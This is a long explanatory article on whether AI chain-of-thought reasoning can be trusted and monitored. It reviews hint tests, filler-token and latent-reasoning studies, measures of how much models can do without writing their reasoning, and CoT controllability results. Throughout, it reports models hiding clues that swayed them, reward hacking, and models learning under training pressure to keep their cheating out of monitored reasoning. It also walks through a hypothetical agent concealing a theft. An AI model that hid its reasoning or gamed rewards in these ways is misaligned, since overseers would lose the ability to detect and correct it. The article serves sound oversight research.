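Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint that Chen and colleagues used. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned them 39.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

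How often the models acknowledged a clue's influence also depended on the kind of clue. They did so in 53.9% of cases when the user suggested an answer, and in 35.5% when the clue made it look as if the model had already given that answer earlier in the conversation. An overseer therefore often cannot tell from the reasoning whether a model is merely sticking to its earlier answer.

These figures also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that three classifiers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, and concludes that such a rate is not an objective property of the model. Small differences between studies, or between a model and its successor, may therefore come from the method of judging, but the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too large to explain that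 way.

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including several closed ones, on questions that each model could usually answer correctly. A switch to a wrong option suggested by a hint was therefore unlikely to be a guess. When the hints were simple, all 11 models chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint, and did so more often than they would have chosen that option by chance. The excess was 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5. When the hints required calculation, the excess was close to zero for most models.

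Dhoot and Hao also separate how often a model follows a clue from how often it conceals that it did. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple clues most often but was only average at concealing them. GPT-5.5 followed them moderately often and concealed them most. Concealment is the greater problem for a monitor, because a model that often follows clues but says so is easy to catch. However, they could see only summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the raw text may have mentioned some of the clues.

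### Incomplete or false

A chain of thought that leaves out a clue may be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test fails to distinguish incomplete reasoning from false reasoning. A short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a model, so researchers should not expect it to name every influence. Models also leave out clues that do not change their answers. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that many models failed to mention a misleading cue even when they kept their original, correct answer.

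Zaman and Srivastava ran a hint test on three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the chains of thought behind a changed answer were unfaithful. They then replaced those chains with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. The models had therefore been using text that counted as unfaithful in the hint test.

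This shows that the text affected the answer, but not that it gave the right reason for it. A model biased toward agreeing with the professor may write an argument for the professor's option, and that argument may then lead it to choose the option. Zaman and Srivastava's own analysis supports something like this, since they found that unmentioned clues can affect the answer partly through the written reasoning. The argument would still mislead someone who wants to know why the model chose that option.

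They also had the models answer each question many times and counted how often at least one chain mentioned the clue. With the professor clue, one model reached nearly 90% within 16 attempts. But a model that mentions the clue in only 13% of its chains would also reach about 89%, and a monitor of a working agent usually has just one chain to read. With two less conspicuous clues, extra attempts made little difference.

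Some chains of thought give a false account of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. Lindsey and colleagues traced its internal computation and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead to 4. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of table lookup, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. It gave that explanation after answering, so this case is weaker evidence about reasoning that a model writes while it works.

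### METR's reply

METR objects that the clues in the usual hint test are too easy to use. A model can follow a remark that a professor favours answer C without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the remark. Like Korbak and colleagues, METR expects more complicated behaviour, such as planning sabotage, to show up in the written reasoning.

METR therefore built 131 clues of varying difficulty. For each one, it measured the probability a model gave to the clue's answer when it had to respond without reasoning. The three clues copied from Anthropic's test scored at least 99% on every model. One of the harder clues was a record of a code change that gave the expected answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002.

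METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B maths problems that were too hard for them, with the clues attached. It collected 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without reasoning. Only three of these runs plausibly contained neither the model's working nor a mention of the clue, and METR thinks it may have mislabelled those three.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. The dream example counts as faithful because the text shows how the model got from 7 + 8 * 2 to 23. Under the stricter definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. METR therefore found that the working appears in the text, but the model's reason for doing it may still be missing or false.

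METR also tested whether a monitor could tell that a model had used a clue. It gave the monitor, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. The monitor correctly classified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It still detected about 99% of the uses of clues that needed no reasoning, even though models were often unfaithful on those clues.

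The monitor's task was easier than many real monitoring tasks. When a model struggles with a problem and then suddenly produces the right number, a reader can suspect that it used a clue even if the reasoning never mentions one. If a model recommends one job applicant over another because of a surname, the reasoning may look normal. METR also had to write a prompt it calls "rather unnatural" to make the models use the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that this prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often than usual.

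The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. METR accepts that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, and Barez and colleagues want developers to keep using it for monitoring. They object to the common practice of treating it as an explanation without further checks. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and 21.7% relied on the text as an account of the model's internal reasoning. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

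Hint tests do show that a model's failure to mention a simple influence is poor evidence that the influence was absent. This matters for bias, flattery and any harmful act that takes no planning. METR's reply applies to acts that take many steps, provided the model has to write those steps down.

### Testing faithfulness and monitorability separately

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers should not use evidence for one property to support claims about another. They distinguish four:

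- Reasoning visibility: an observer can read some form of the reasoning.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the text reflects the internal computation that produced the answer.
- Mechanistic localisability: researchers can find a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour.
- Behavioural monitorability: a particular monitor detects the behaviour in new cases better than a simple baseline.

Two case studies used three open-weight reasoning models: DeepSeek-14B, DeepSeek-70B and QwQ-32B. In the one on computer security, the models examined 200 pieces of code and wrote whether each had a vulnerability, what type it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it.

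To look for signs of faithfulness, the researchers fed DeepSeek-14B's analyses back into it and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on its internal activations. The probes identified quite accurately whether an analysis contained a given step, such as naming a vulnerability, but classifiers given only the text did about as well. The probes may therefore have detected only that the model was reading about a vulnerability, not that it had used this step to reach its answer.

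The researchers ran a more direct test by suppressing the activation pattern that the probe associated with naming a vulnerability. DeepSeek-14B then changed its verdict on 15 of 59 programs, compared with 5 to 11 when the researchers suppressed random patterns instead. It also stopped naming a vulnerability in 13 of the 27 cases where it had done so before. This suggests that whatever produces the written step also affects the answer. The evidence is thin, however, because the researchers could extract both verdicts for only 36 of the 59 programs, and the difference in verdicts narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

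They then had a jury of three OpenAI models mark each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They gave the jury the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. The jury matched the human label for 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, while a rule that marked every analysis correct would have matched 53%. The jury also did worse than that rule on the other two models. It marked only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

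In one case the jury got wrong, the model claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. All the jurors accepted this, but it is wrong because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it stop at the same null character. The jurors could read the model's reasoning but did not know enough about the code to see the error.

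Such a jury would do better in ordinary use than in this test, because Li and colleagues deliberately included a large share of cases that monitors get wrong. A jury of models from three companies did beat the baseline on two of the models when it only had to separate correct analyses from all others, although many of one juror's votes were missing.

The other study examines whether a monitor's success shows that the reasoning is faithful. The researchers took 398 exam questions and added a false statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. DeepSeek-14B chose that option on 112 questions, including 48 that it had answered correctly without the statement. GPT-5.4 acted as the monitor, with access to the reasoning and the correct answers. It sorted 11 swayed and 11 unswayed answers without a mistake.

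Comparing each answer with the answer key would have given the same result as the monitor without using the reasoning, because all the swayed answers were wrong and all the others were right.

Li and colleagues also tried to find where in DeepSeek-14B the professor's supposed opinion took effect. They copied activations from runs without the opinion into runs with it, and measured how far this moved the model back towards the correct answer. One of seven tests found promising places in the model, but the effect disappeared on new cases. In the cases they selected for study, 73% of the chains of thought mentioned the professor. It is still unknown whether these mentions describe what the opinion did inside the model.

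| Property | Security study | Professor study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility | Raw text available | Raw text available |
| Faithfulness | Some causal evidence | Unresolved |
| Localisability | Not tested | Not found in seven tests |
| Monitorability | Jury below the baseline | All 22 cases correct, but the answers alone were enough |

Neither study cleanly separates faithfulness from monitorability, which would require either reasoning known to be faithful that a competent monitor cannot use, or a monitor that succeeds by reading reasoning known to be false. Li and colleagues claim only that each property needs its own evidence, and their control experiments support this well. The probes would have looked like strong evidence of faithfulness if the study had not included classifiers that read only the text. The comparison with the answer key likewise kept the monitor's perfect score from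 looking like evidence that reading the reasoning helps.

They propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should state whether they have tested or assumed each of two links, the one from the model's computation to its text and the one from that text to the monitor's verdict. By this standard, their own results would justify using the monitor to flag swayed answers on similar questions, but not showing students the chain of thought as an account of how the model reached its answer.

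### What outsiders can still test

Researchers outside the AI companies can run few of these tests on the models whose reasoning is always on. This is an inference from the companies' documentation, mainly Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Fable 5.2, which lists the restrictions but not their effect on research.

| Test | What the researcher has to do | On Claude Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
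| Hint test | Add a clue and look for it in the reasoning | Possible, but only with a summary of the reasoning |
| Cutting the reasoning short | Stop the model partway and make it answer | Not possible, because a token cap ends the response without an answer and the API does not let customers start the answer themselves |
| Inserting a mistake or rewording | Change the text of the reasoning | Not possible, because the reasoning is encrypted |
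| Measuring what the model can do without reasoning | Make the model answer at once | No reliable way, because the API rejects the off setting |

The hint test still works on summaries of the reasoning, but less well. If a summary does not mention the hint, either the model or the summariser may have left it out. If the summary does mention it, that is more informative, provided the summariser did not add it.

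Fable 5.2 probably skips reasoning on the questions where it needs reasoning least, so those questions cannot serve as a baseline for harder ones.

Customers can make one crude edit by deleting the reasoning blocks from earlier turns of a long task, then check whether the agent acts differently. But the model can reason again before its next action and may reconstruct the deleted reasoning, so unchanged behaviour cannot show whether the earlier reasoning mattered.

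Outside researchers have relied on the options that are now missing. METR's measure of a clue's difficulty requires the model to answer without reasoning, and Dhoot and Hao also forced models to answer this way. For *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) switched reasoning off and wrote the start of the models' answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra poses a similar problem.

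Researchers can still run all of these tests on open-weight models, but the results may not carry over to the leading closed models, since Young found wide differences even among open-weight ones. To measure the faithfulness of Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra properly, outside researchers would need the developer to give them the raw reasoning and a way to edit it or switch it off.

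## Whether the model needs to write its reasoning down

The hint and editing tests show that a chain of thought can omit or misstate a cause of the answer. Monitoring can still work if a weaker form of the third premise holds: when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the steps needed to solve it must appear in the text, whatever the model writes about its motives. How much protection this gives depends on how hard a task must be before the model needs the text, and that threshold rose sharply in 2026.

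### The necessity argument

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues wrote that they expect most of the gravest harmful acts, such as sabotage that avoids detection, to require a long series of dependent reasoning steps. A transformer can take only a limited number of these steps before it has to write down a result, so a longer series must pass through the text, which people can by default understand. They call this the "externalized reasoning property". They also suggest testing whether models can hide harmful reasoning on purpose, and cite as an example a 2025 paper by their co-author Scott Emmons of Google DeepMind and others.

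Suppose an agent that keeps a company's accounts wants to hide a theft of $48,000. It has to spread the money over twelve months so that no month looks odd, and each month's amount depends on how much the other months cover. If the agent can't work this out internally, it has to write the amounts in its reasoning, though it could still call them rounding adjustments. A monitor would then see the arithmetic without the motive, which is better than seeing nothing but may not raise an alarm.

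The argument covers only text that the model uses to reach its answer. OpenAI writes that the chain of thought "contains thinking that helps the model reach its final answer", but a model can also keep writing after its answer is settled. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, who could read a model's final answer from its internal activations long before a monitor could detect it in the text. What the model writes after that point may only justify the answer. If the agent in the example had already settled the twelve amounts internally, it could fill a page with remarks about seasonal trends and would not need to write down the real calculation.

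An overseer needs to know a model's no-CoT capability, meaning how hard a task it can do without writing any reasoning. The model has to write out its reasoning to do harder tasks, but on easier ones the overseer depends on the model's tendency to write it down anyway.

### Filler tokens

In early experiments with rows of dots, models gained nothing from meaningless text. In 2024 Pfau and colleagues found that such padding could help, but only if the model had been specially trained to use it. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported that recent models benefited without this training.

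Baherwani and colleagues followed this up in July 2026 with a study of 13 models. They placed filler tokens between the question and the answer, using a fixed sequence such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or a list of animals. The sequence is the same for every question, so it can't contain any reasoning about a particular one. But the model runs its layers on each filler token, so it can do more computation before it answers. Filler lets the model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in a row, because a fixed sequence can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first.

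The researchers use three criteria for what they call invisible reasoning:

- Accuracy rises when filler comes before the answer.
- The size of the gain depends on which filler the model gets.
- Different models do best with different fillers, which suggests that the meaning of the words is not what helps.

Each model saw ten solved examples and then had to answer a new question at once, with or without filler. One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. The other was arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. These are some of the results with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler:

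| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | Nested arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
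| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

Baherwani and colleagues put the largest gain at 13 percentage points. They also report a 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, but that model's API does not let researchers write the start of an answer, and the team warns that selection effects may have distorted the figure.

The scores without filler may matter more than the gains from filler. Without reasoning or filler, GPT-5.2 got 23.2% of the nested arithmetic and 33.2% of the multiplications right, while GPT-5.5 got 99.8% and 98.5%. Both figures come with the same warning about selection effects. If they are even roughly right, a few months of ordinary development improved arithmetic without written reasoning far more than any filler did.

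It is also unclear how much of the gain from filler comes from reasoning about the question. Some evidence suggests that such reasoning plays a part. The researchers trained simple classifiers on Qwen3-235B's activations over the filler, in a task that involved counting the variables used in a piece of code. From the fifteenth layer on, the classifiers predicted the right answer better over animal names, which had helped the model a lot, than over Fibonacci numbers, which had helped it little. But filler still improved Qwen's multiplication in one setting where the researchers had blocked the filler positions from accessing the question, so that gain did not come from reasoning about the question there. With Qwen3.5-397B, some word lists cut accuracy to almost nothing because the model abandoned the short answer format, so filler can also change a model's behaviour in ways that have little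 to do with extra computation.

Baherwani and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.5 a second goal. The system prompt told it to multiply as usual but to answer "N/A" if the product was odd. For example, it should answer "N/A" for 4,321 × 1,357, because the product, 5,863,597, is odd. Filler raised its success on odd products from 33.5% to 44.5%, and its ordinary multiplication stayed as accurate as before. The experiment shows that a model can act on an extra condition without mentioning it in the text. This condition was very easy to check, though, because a product is odd only when both factors are odd, and their last digits show whether they are. Opus 4.5 made no significant gain on the two harder conditions, which involved remainders after division by 3 and by 7.

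A bigger worry is that a model might use sensible-looking reasoning the way these models used filler, as room for some other calculation. The study did not test natural reasoning text as filler. It did include an attempt to train Qwen3-235B to do part of the work on one question while writing about another, but the model learned to game the reward instead.

### How hard a problem models can solve unwritten

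In its tests of models before release, AISI has tracked several properties that monitoring relies on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's accompanying blog post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), opens with the same conclusion.

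The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in AISI's tests managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. The abstract of AISI's report supports an increase but gives no times, so the exact figures depend on Ifeng's account of the blog post.

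The minutes measure a problem's difficulty by estimating how long a person would need to solve it, presumably with pen and paper. They don't measure how long the model takes, or show that it follows the same steps as the student. Someone may spend half an hour on a competition problem looking for the right idea and five minutes carrying it out, while a model that has seen thousands of similar problems might find the idea at once. The necessity argument is about how many dependent steps a model can take without writing them down, and minutes of human effort are only a rough guide to that.

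A separate estimate from September agrees fairly well with AISI's. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an online post, estimates how long a task can be, in human time, for the model to succeed half the time without writing its reasoning down. Since Astra's reasoning has no off setting, the researchers set effort to low and told the model to give its final answer as the first token. This instruction almost always stopped the model from reasoning in text, and in one series of about 71,000 samples it produced no reasoning tokens at all.

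Their difficulty was that the tasks had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, so its success rate hardly fell as the tasks got longer. The estimate then depends heavily on how the researchers deal with this:

| Method, short-answer tasks only | Estimated task length at 50% success |
| --- | --- |
| Use the real tasks as they are | 2.5 hours |
| Leave out the sets on which Astra is near perfect | 9 minutes |
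| Add ten imaginary sets that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assume Astra fails them all | 19 minutes |

They trust the last method most and conclude that the true figure is between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. One reader objected that nothing in the data justified the imaginary failures. The reply was that Astra already does badly on much shorter puzzles, so it would be strange if it could solve a 32-hour problem without writing its reasoning down. The reply seems reasonable, but it means the upper end of the range is largely a judgement.

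Even the cautious figures are a large increase over the 3 minutes or so that the same method had given for GPT-5.5. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

Astra's ability to work without writing its reasoning down is very uneven, however. It got 77% of competition maths problems right, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and 55% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, compared with 1%. It made no mistakes on a lookup task with up to ten steps in a row, although according to the necessity argument, a model can't do this kind of serial work beyond some length without writing it down. But it solved only 31% of the sudokus and 24% of the crossword clues. The estimated length of the tasks it can complete also drops well below the headline figure, to about a minute and a half, when it has to succeed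 80% of the time.

For Astra too, 500 filler tokens of counting raised the score on competition maths, by about 12 points. A test that makes the model answer immediately may therefore understate what it can do when it has other text to write.

When Astra came out, Greenblatt wrote that it seemed to solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head" and called this "extremely concerning". TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) also mentions reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed, that the company had deliberately limited what can be seen of the model's reasoning in order to improve its capabilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Both men had signed the 2025 position paper. Two months later OpenAI published Pachocki and colleagues' *What affects chain-of-thought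 monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which found that better base models and some architectural changes improve what a model can do without a chain of thought. A developer can therefore reduce a model's need to write its reasoning down just by making the model more capable, without meaning to hide anything.

### Latent reasoning

The models discussed so far normally reason in text, but a developer could also build one that reasons without it. In latent reasoning, the model feeds the whole internal state of its last layer back in as the next input instead of picking a word at the end of each step. It repeats this a few times before writing its answer. This saves money, because a handful of internal states can replace a long text. It also removes the limit that the necessity argument depends on, since results can now travel from the last layer to the first in a form no one can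 read.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested in August how much an overseer loses. They compared four versions of a small Llama model with about a billion parameters, on school maths problems and on common-sense questions:

| Version | What happens before the answer |
| --- | --- |
| No chain of thought | Nothing |
| Explicit | The model writes short steps, such as 3 × 400 = 1200 |
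| CODI | The model passes through a few latent states, and its training matches only the state just before the answer to that of a model that writes |
| SIM-CoT | As in CODI, but each latent state also has to match one written step |

As in other hint tests, some questions came with a remark such as "I think the answer is 1020", and the monitor had to detect whether the remark had changed the model's answer. The suggested answer was always correct, because a wrong one would have made the monitor's job too easy. These models rarely arrive at a particular wrong answer by themselves, so the monitor could have detected the remark's influence from the answer alone.

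At first the versions relied on hints to very different degrees. CODI even did worse on maths when given the correct answer, scoring 30.7% compared with 55.5% without it. Differences between monitors might therefore have reflected how often each version used the hint. To compare the versions across a range of reliance, Ferreira and colleagues trained all four to use hints and saved copies as reliance grew. In the final copies, the hint raised the share of correct answers by between 29 and 74 percentage points, depending on the version and the task.

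They found that latent reasoning was not necessarily harder to monitor. A probe that reads the model's activations while it writes its answer worked most consistently, for both written and latent reasoning. On maths, monitors that read the written steps could do as well as the probe. For example, if the steps lead to 70 and the model then answers 60, the mismatch suggests that it took the 60 from somewhere else. The written text helped much less on the common-sense questions, where many lines of reasoning can support the same answer. The researchers also translated the latent states back into words. Monitors trained on those translations did as well as the probe on maths but not on the common-sense questions.

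The result is encouraging for developers but doesn't help customers, who can't read the model's activations. It also comes from a very small model, and the probes were trained on labelled examples of the behaviour they were looking for. A hint is a simple influence that acts on the answer immediately. It is much harder to know whether a probe could find a plan that a large model had worked out in latent states to carry out several hours later, and the training examples would be harder to label.

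### Long tasks

A model that always reasons may still not depend on what it writes, and more capable models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. GPT-5.5 would usually fail a 15-minute problem without written working, while GPT-6 Astra may solve it about half the time. If both models write out the solution, the two texts could look identical, even though GPT-6 Astra may not have needed to write it. An overseer therefore can't count on GPT-6 Astra needing to write down its reasoning for a harmful act of the same difficulty, and has to rely on the model's habit of doing so.

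The best reply is that the most serious harms take far longer than this. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models had to take over a well-defended simulated company network with no planted weakness. They had to form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with a median time of 42.6 hours. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens. These are the models' running times, so they can't be compared directly with estimates of how long a task takes a person. But a skilled person would probably need far longer for such an attack than 8 minutes to an hour, the range the September post gives for tasks Astra can do without writing its reasoning down. If the researchers add only one imaginary set of tasks instead of ten, their middle estimate rises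 to between 1.1 and 1.6 hours, which is still too short for an attack of this kind.

Errors compound over unwritten steps, which supports the same reply. If a secret plan needs ten such steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the plan works about 11% of the time, unless the agent can notice its mistakes and try again. Ifeng reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is difficult to hide or takes long reasoning, although it sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is pessimistic about reading the chain of thought, but agrees that "for now" monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

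But a long task may involve only brief reasoning about the harmful part. In the comments on the September estimate, one reader points out that in a few minutes a person can wonder whether to escape and think of harmless-looking ways to find out how. An agent could do that again at every step of a long task. Another reader replies that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, provided that AI companies are reasonably competent and the model did not deliberately underperform in the test.

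The architecture partly supports the second reader. If an agent works out a plan internally at one step, its early layers can use that plan at the next step only if something it wrote carries the plan forward. Otherwise it has to work the plan out again, within the same limit on depth. But tool calls are text too, and an agent could keep track of its progress in a file name, a code comment or the order of its commands. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that when OpenAI tested Astra at its highest reasoning settings, some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning text. It does not say how difficult those attacks were, but they mean that an overseer who relies on the model needing to write its reasoning down has to look for that reasoning in its actions as well as in its chain of thought.

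## How training and instructions change what models write

A model that has to write its reasoning down still has some freedom in how it words the text and what it leaves out. The argument's fourth premise is that the model does not use this freedom to hide what it is doing, and the fifth is that this remains true after further training. A developer can unintentionally undermine both premises by rewarding the model based on how its reasoning reads.

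### Rewarding reasoning for how it reads

Suppose a developer trains the agent that rounded refunds to the nearest 50 cents. As in DeepSeek's method, the agent makes 16 attempts at the task, and training favours those that score above the group's average. In six attempts the agent looks for the real fault and fails. In the other ten it rounds the refunds and passes the tests, and in eight of those it admits in its reasoning that this is a trick. The last two columns show each attempt's score relative to the group, first when only the tests count, then when the developer also withholds the reward from any attempt with an admission.

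| What the agent does | Attempts | Score when only the tests count | Score when admissions lose the reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks for the fault and fails | 6 | −1.29 | −0.38 |
| Rounds the refunds and admits the trick | 8 | +0.77 | −0.38 |
| Rounds the refunds without admitting it | 2 | +0.77 | +2.65 |

When the reward depends only on the tests, training favours all ten tricks equally, whatever the agent writes about them. With the penalty, training strongly favours the two silent tricks. The agent learns to leave out the admission because the trick itself is still rewarded. If some attempts had found the real fault, they would have received the same reward as the silent tricks, and the penalty might have helped.

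*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, the March 2025 OpenAI paper in which coding agents wrote "Let's hack", demonstrated both effects. Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a reasoning model on programming tasks whose tests it could cheat. GPT-4o monitored the model's chain of thought, and the model lost reward when GPT-4o detected an intention to cheat. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved. With more of it, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped showing the intention in its reasoning, so the monitor no longer caught it.

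Google has since found a similar pattern. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the company's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning and was not part of any production model. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while the frequency of hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

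If hacks became more common at the same rate as the signs of them, there would have been 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor would still have had something to read in most cases. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the change.

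Training can make reasoning harder to monitor in ways other than penalising bad thoughts. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, worked with three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to get past a monitor, and the third had been trained on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three after extra training that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Further training can therefore improve monitorability as well as reduce it, at least in models that researchers have degraded on purpose.

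Developers have also put training pressure on reasoning by accident. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given its reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes used to train Claude Mythos Preview. The company was unsure how much this had changed the model's reasoning. OpenAI has also reported accidentally grading chains of thought in some of its training, and found no clear evidence that this had made the models harder to monitor.

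If a grader accidentally receives the model's reasoning during training, the harm depends on the kind of grader. A program that only runs test cases would give the same reward either way. A language model that judges response quality might mark a response down for an ugly remark in the reasoning, even if nobody had asked it to. The developer usually can't measure the effect directly, because that would require training a second copy of the model without the error.

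### Testing whether models can control their reasoning

A model may also shape its reasoning on purpose, if it can. Ideally, researchers would test whether models that have developed harmful goals of their own can disguise their reasoning from a monitor. Such tests are hard to arrange, so researchers instead measure controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the content or form of its chain of thought. They give the model a problem and a harmless rule for its reasoning, then count how often it follows the rule.

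In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities published CoT-Control, a set of over 13,000 such tests. Each test pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one rule, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that all 13 models tested did badly. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking a rule and then carried on, so they had understood the rules.

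In one such failure, described in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.2 was supposed to keep the word "XOR", the name of a logical operation, out of its reasoning. It used the word several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times. Models obeyed rules about their final output much more often, between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time.

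Accounts of the study give different highest scores for controlling reasoning. OpenAI gives 15.4% as the maximum "for any current frontier model", while The Decoder gives 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both figures can be right if OpenAI did not count Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by then a year old, as a current frontier model. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* appears to contradict The Decoder because it lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the 13 models but gives 15.4% as the top score for all of them.

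Shivam's list also shows that the study left out Google's models. It has five models from OpenAI's hosted range, three from Anthropic and five open-weight models. In October Cheng reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before CoT-Control existed, scored higher than any current model, and that even weaker Gemini models controlled their reasoning better than OpenAI's. If this is right, the finding that frontier models could barely control their reasoning was already wrong about at least one of them when OpenAI announced it. But Cheng's comparison is a short forum post, and Google has a more detailed account of why its models differ.

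The study also looked at what raises and lowers controllability:

- Larger open-weight models scored higher, although the effect tapered off with size.
- Models scored lower when they reasoned for longer.
- Reinforcement learning on maths cut the score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open-weight model, by more than a factor of ten.
- Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by up to four percentage points.

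An automated search for better prompts helped on the rules it had practised on, but did little for new kinds of rule.

These results were encouraging because developers were giving their models more reinforcement learning and more time to reason, and both seemed to make the reasoning harder to control. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but admitted that it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. It promised to report them for each new frontier model as an early warning. The first model it reported on was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which obeyed the rule in only 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters.

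### The rise in GPT-6 Astra

The warning came six months after the study. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three of the company's models on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Chains of thought that obeyed the rule |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI compares chains of thought of similar length because a rule is easier to follow for three sentences than for three pages. Otherwise, a model that wrote less would look better at controlling its writing. GPT-5.4's score of 0.3% does not belong in the same table, because 10,000 characters of English is roughly 2,500 tokens. The increase appears in all three of OpenAI's question sets and for all eight types of rule, so one unusually easy rule can't explain it.

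A model can get a high score without hiding anything. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model had to solve a physics problem about decaying particles while alternating between capital and lowercase letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether and how to follow the rule, and then broke it. Astra followed the rule from the first word, but its reasoning still contained the formula, the numbers and the choice of answer, all of which a monitor could read despite the odd capitalization.

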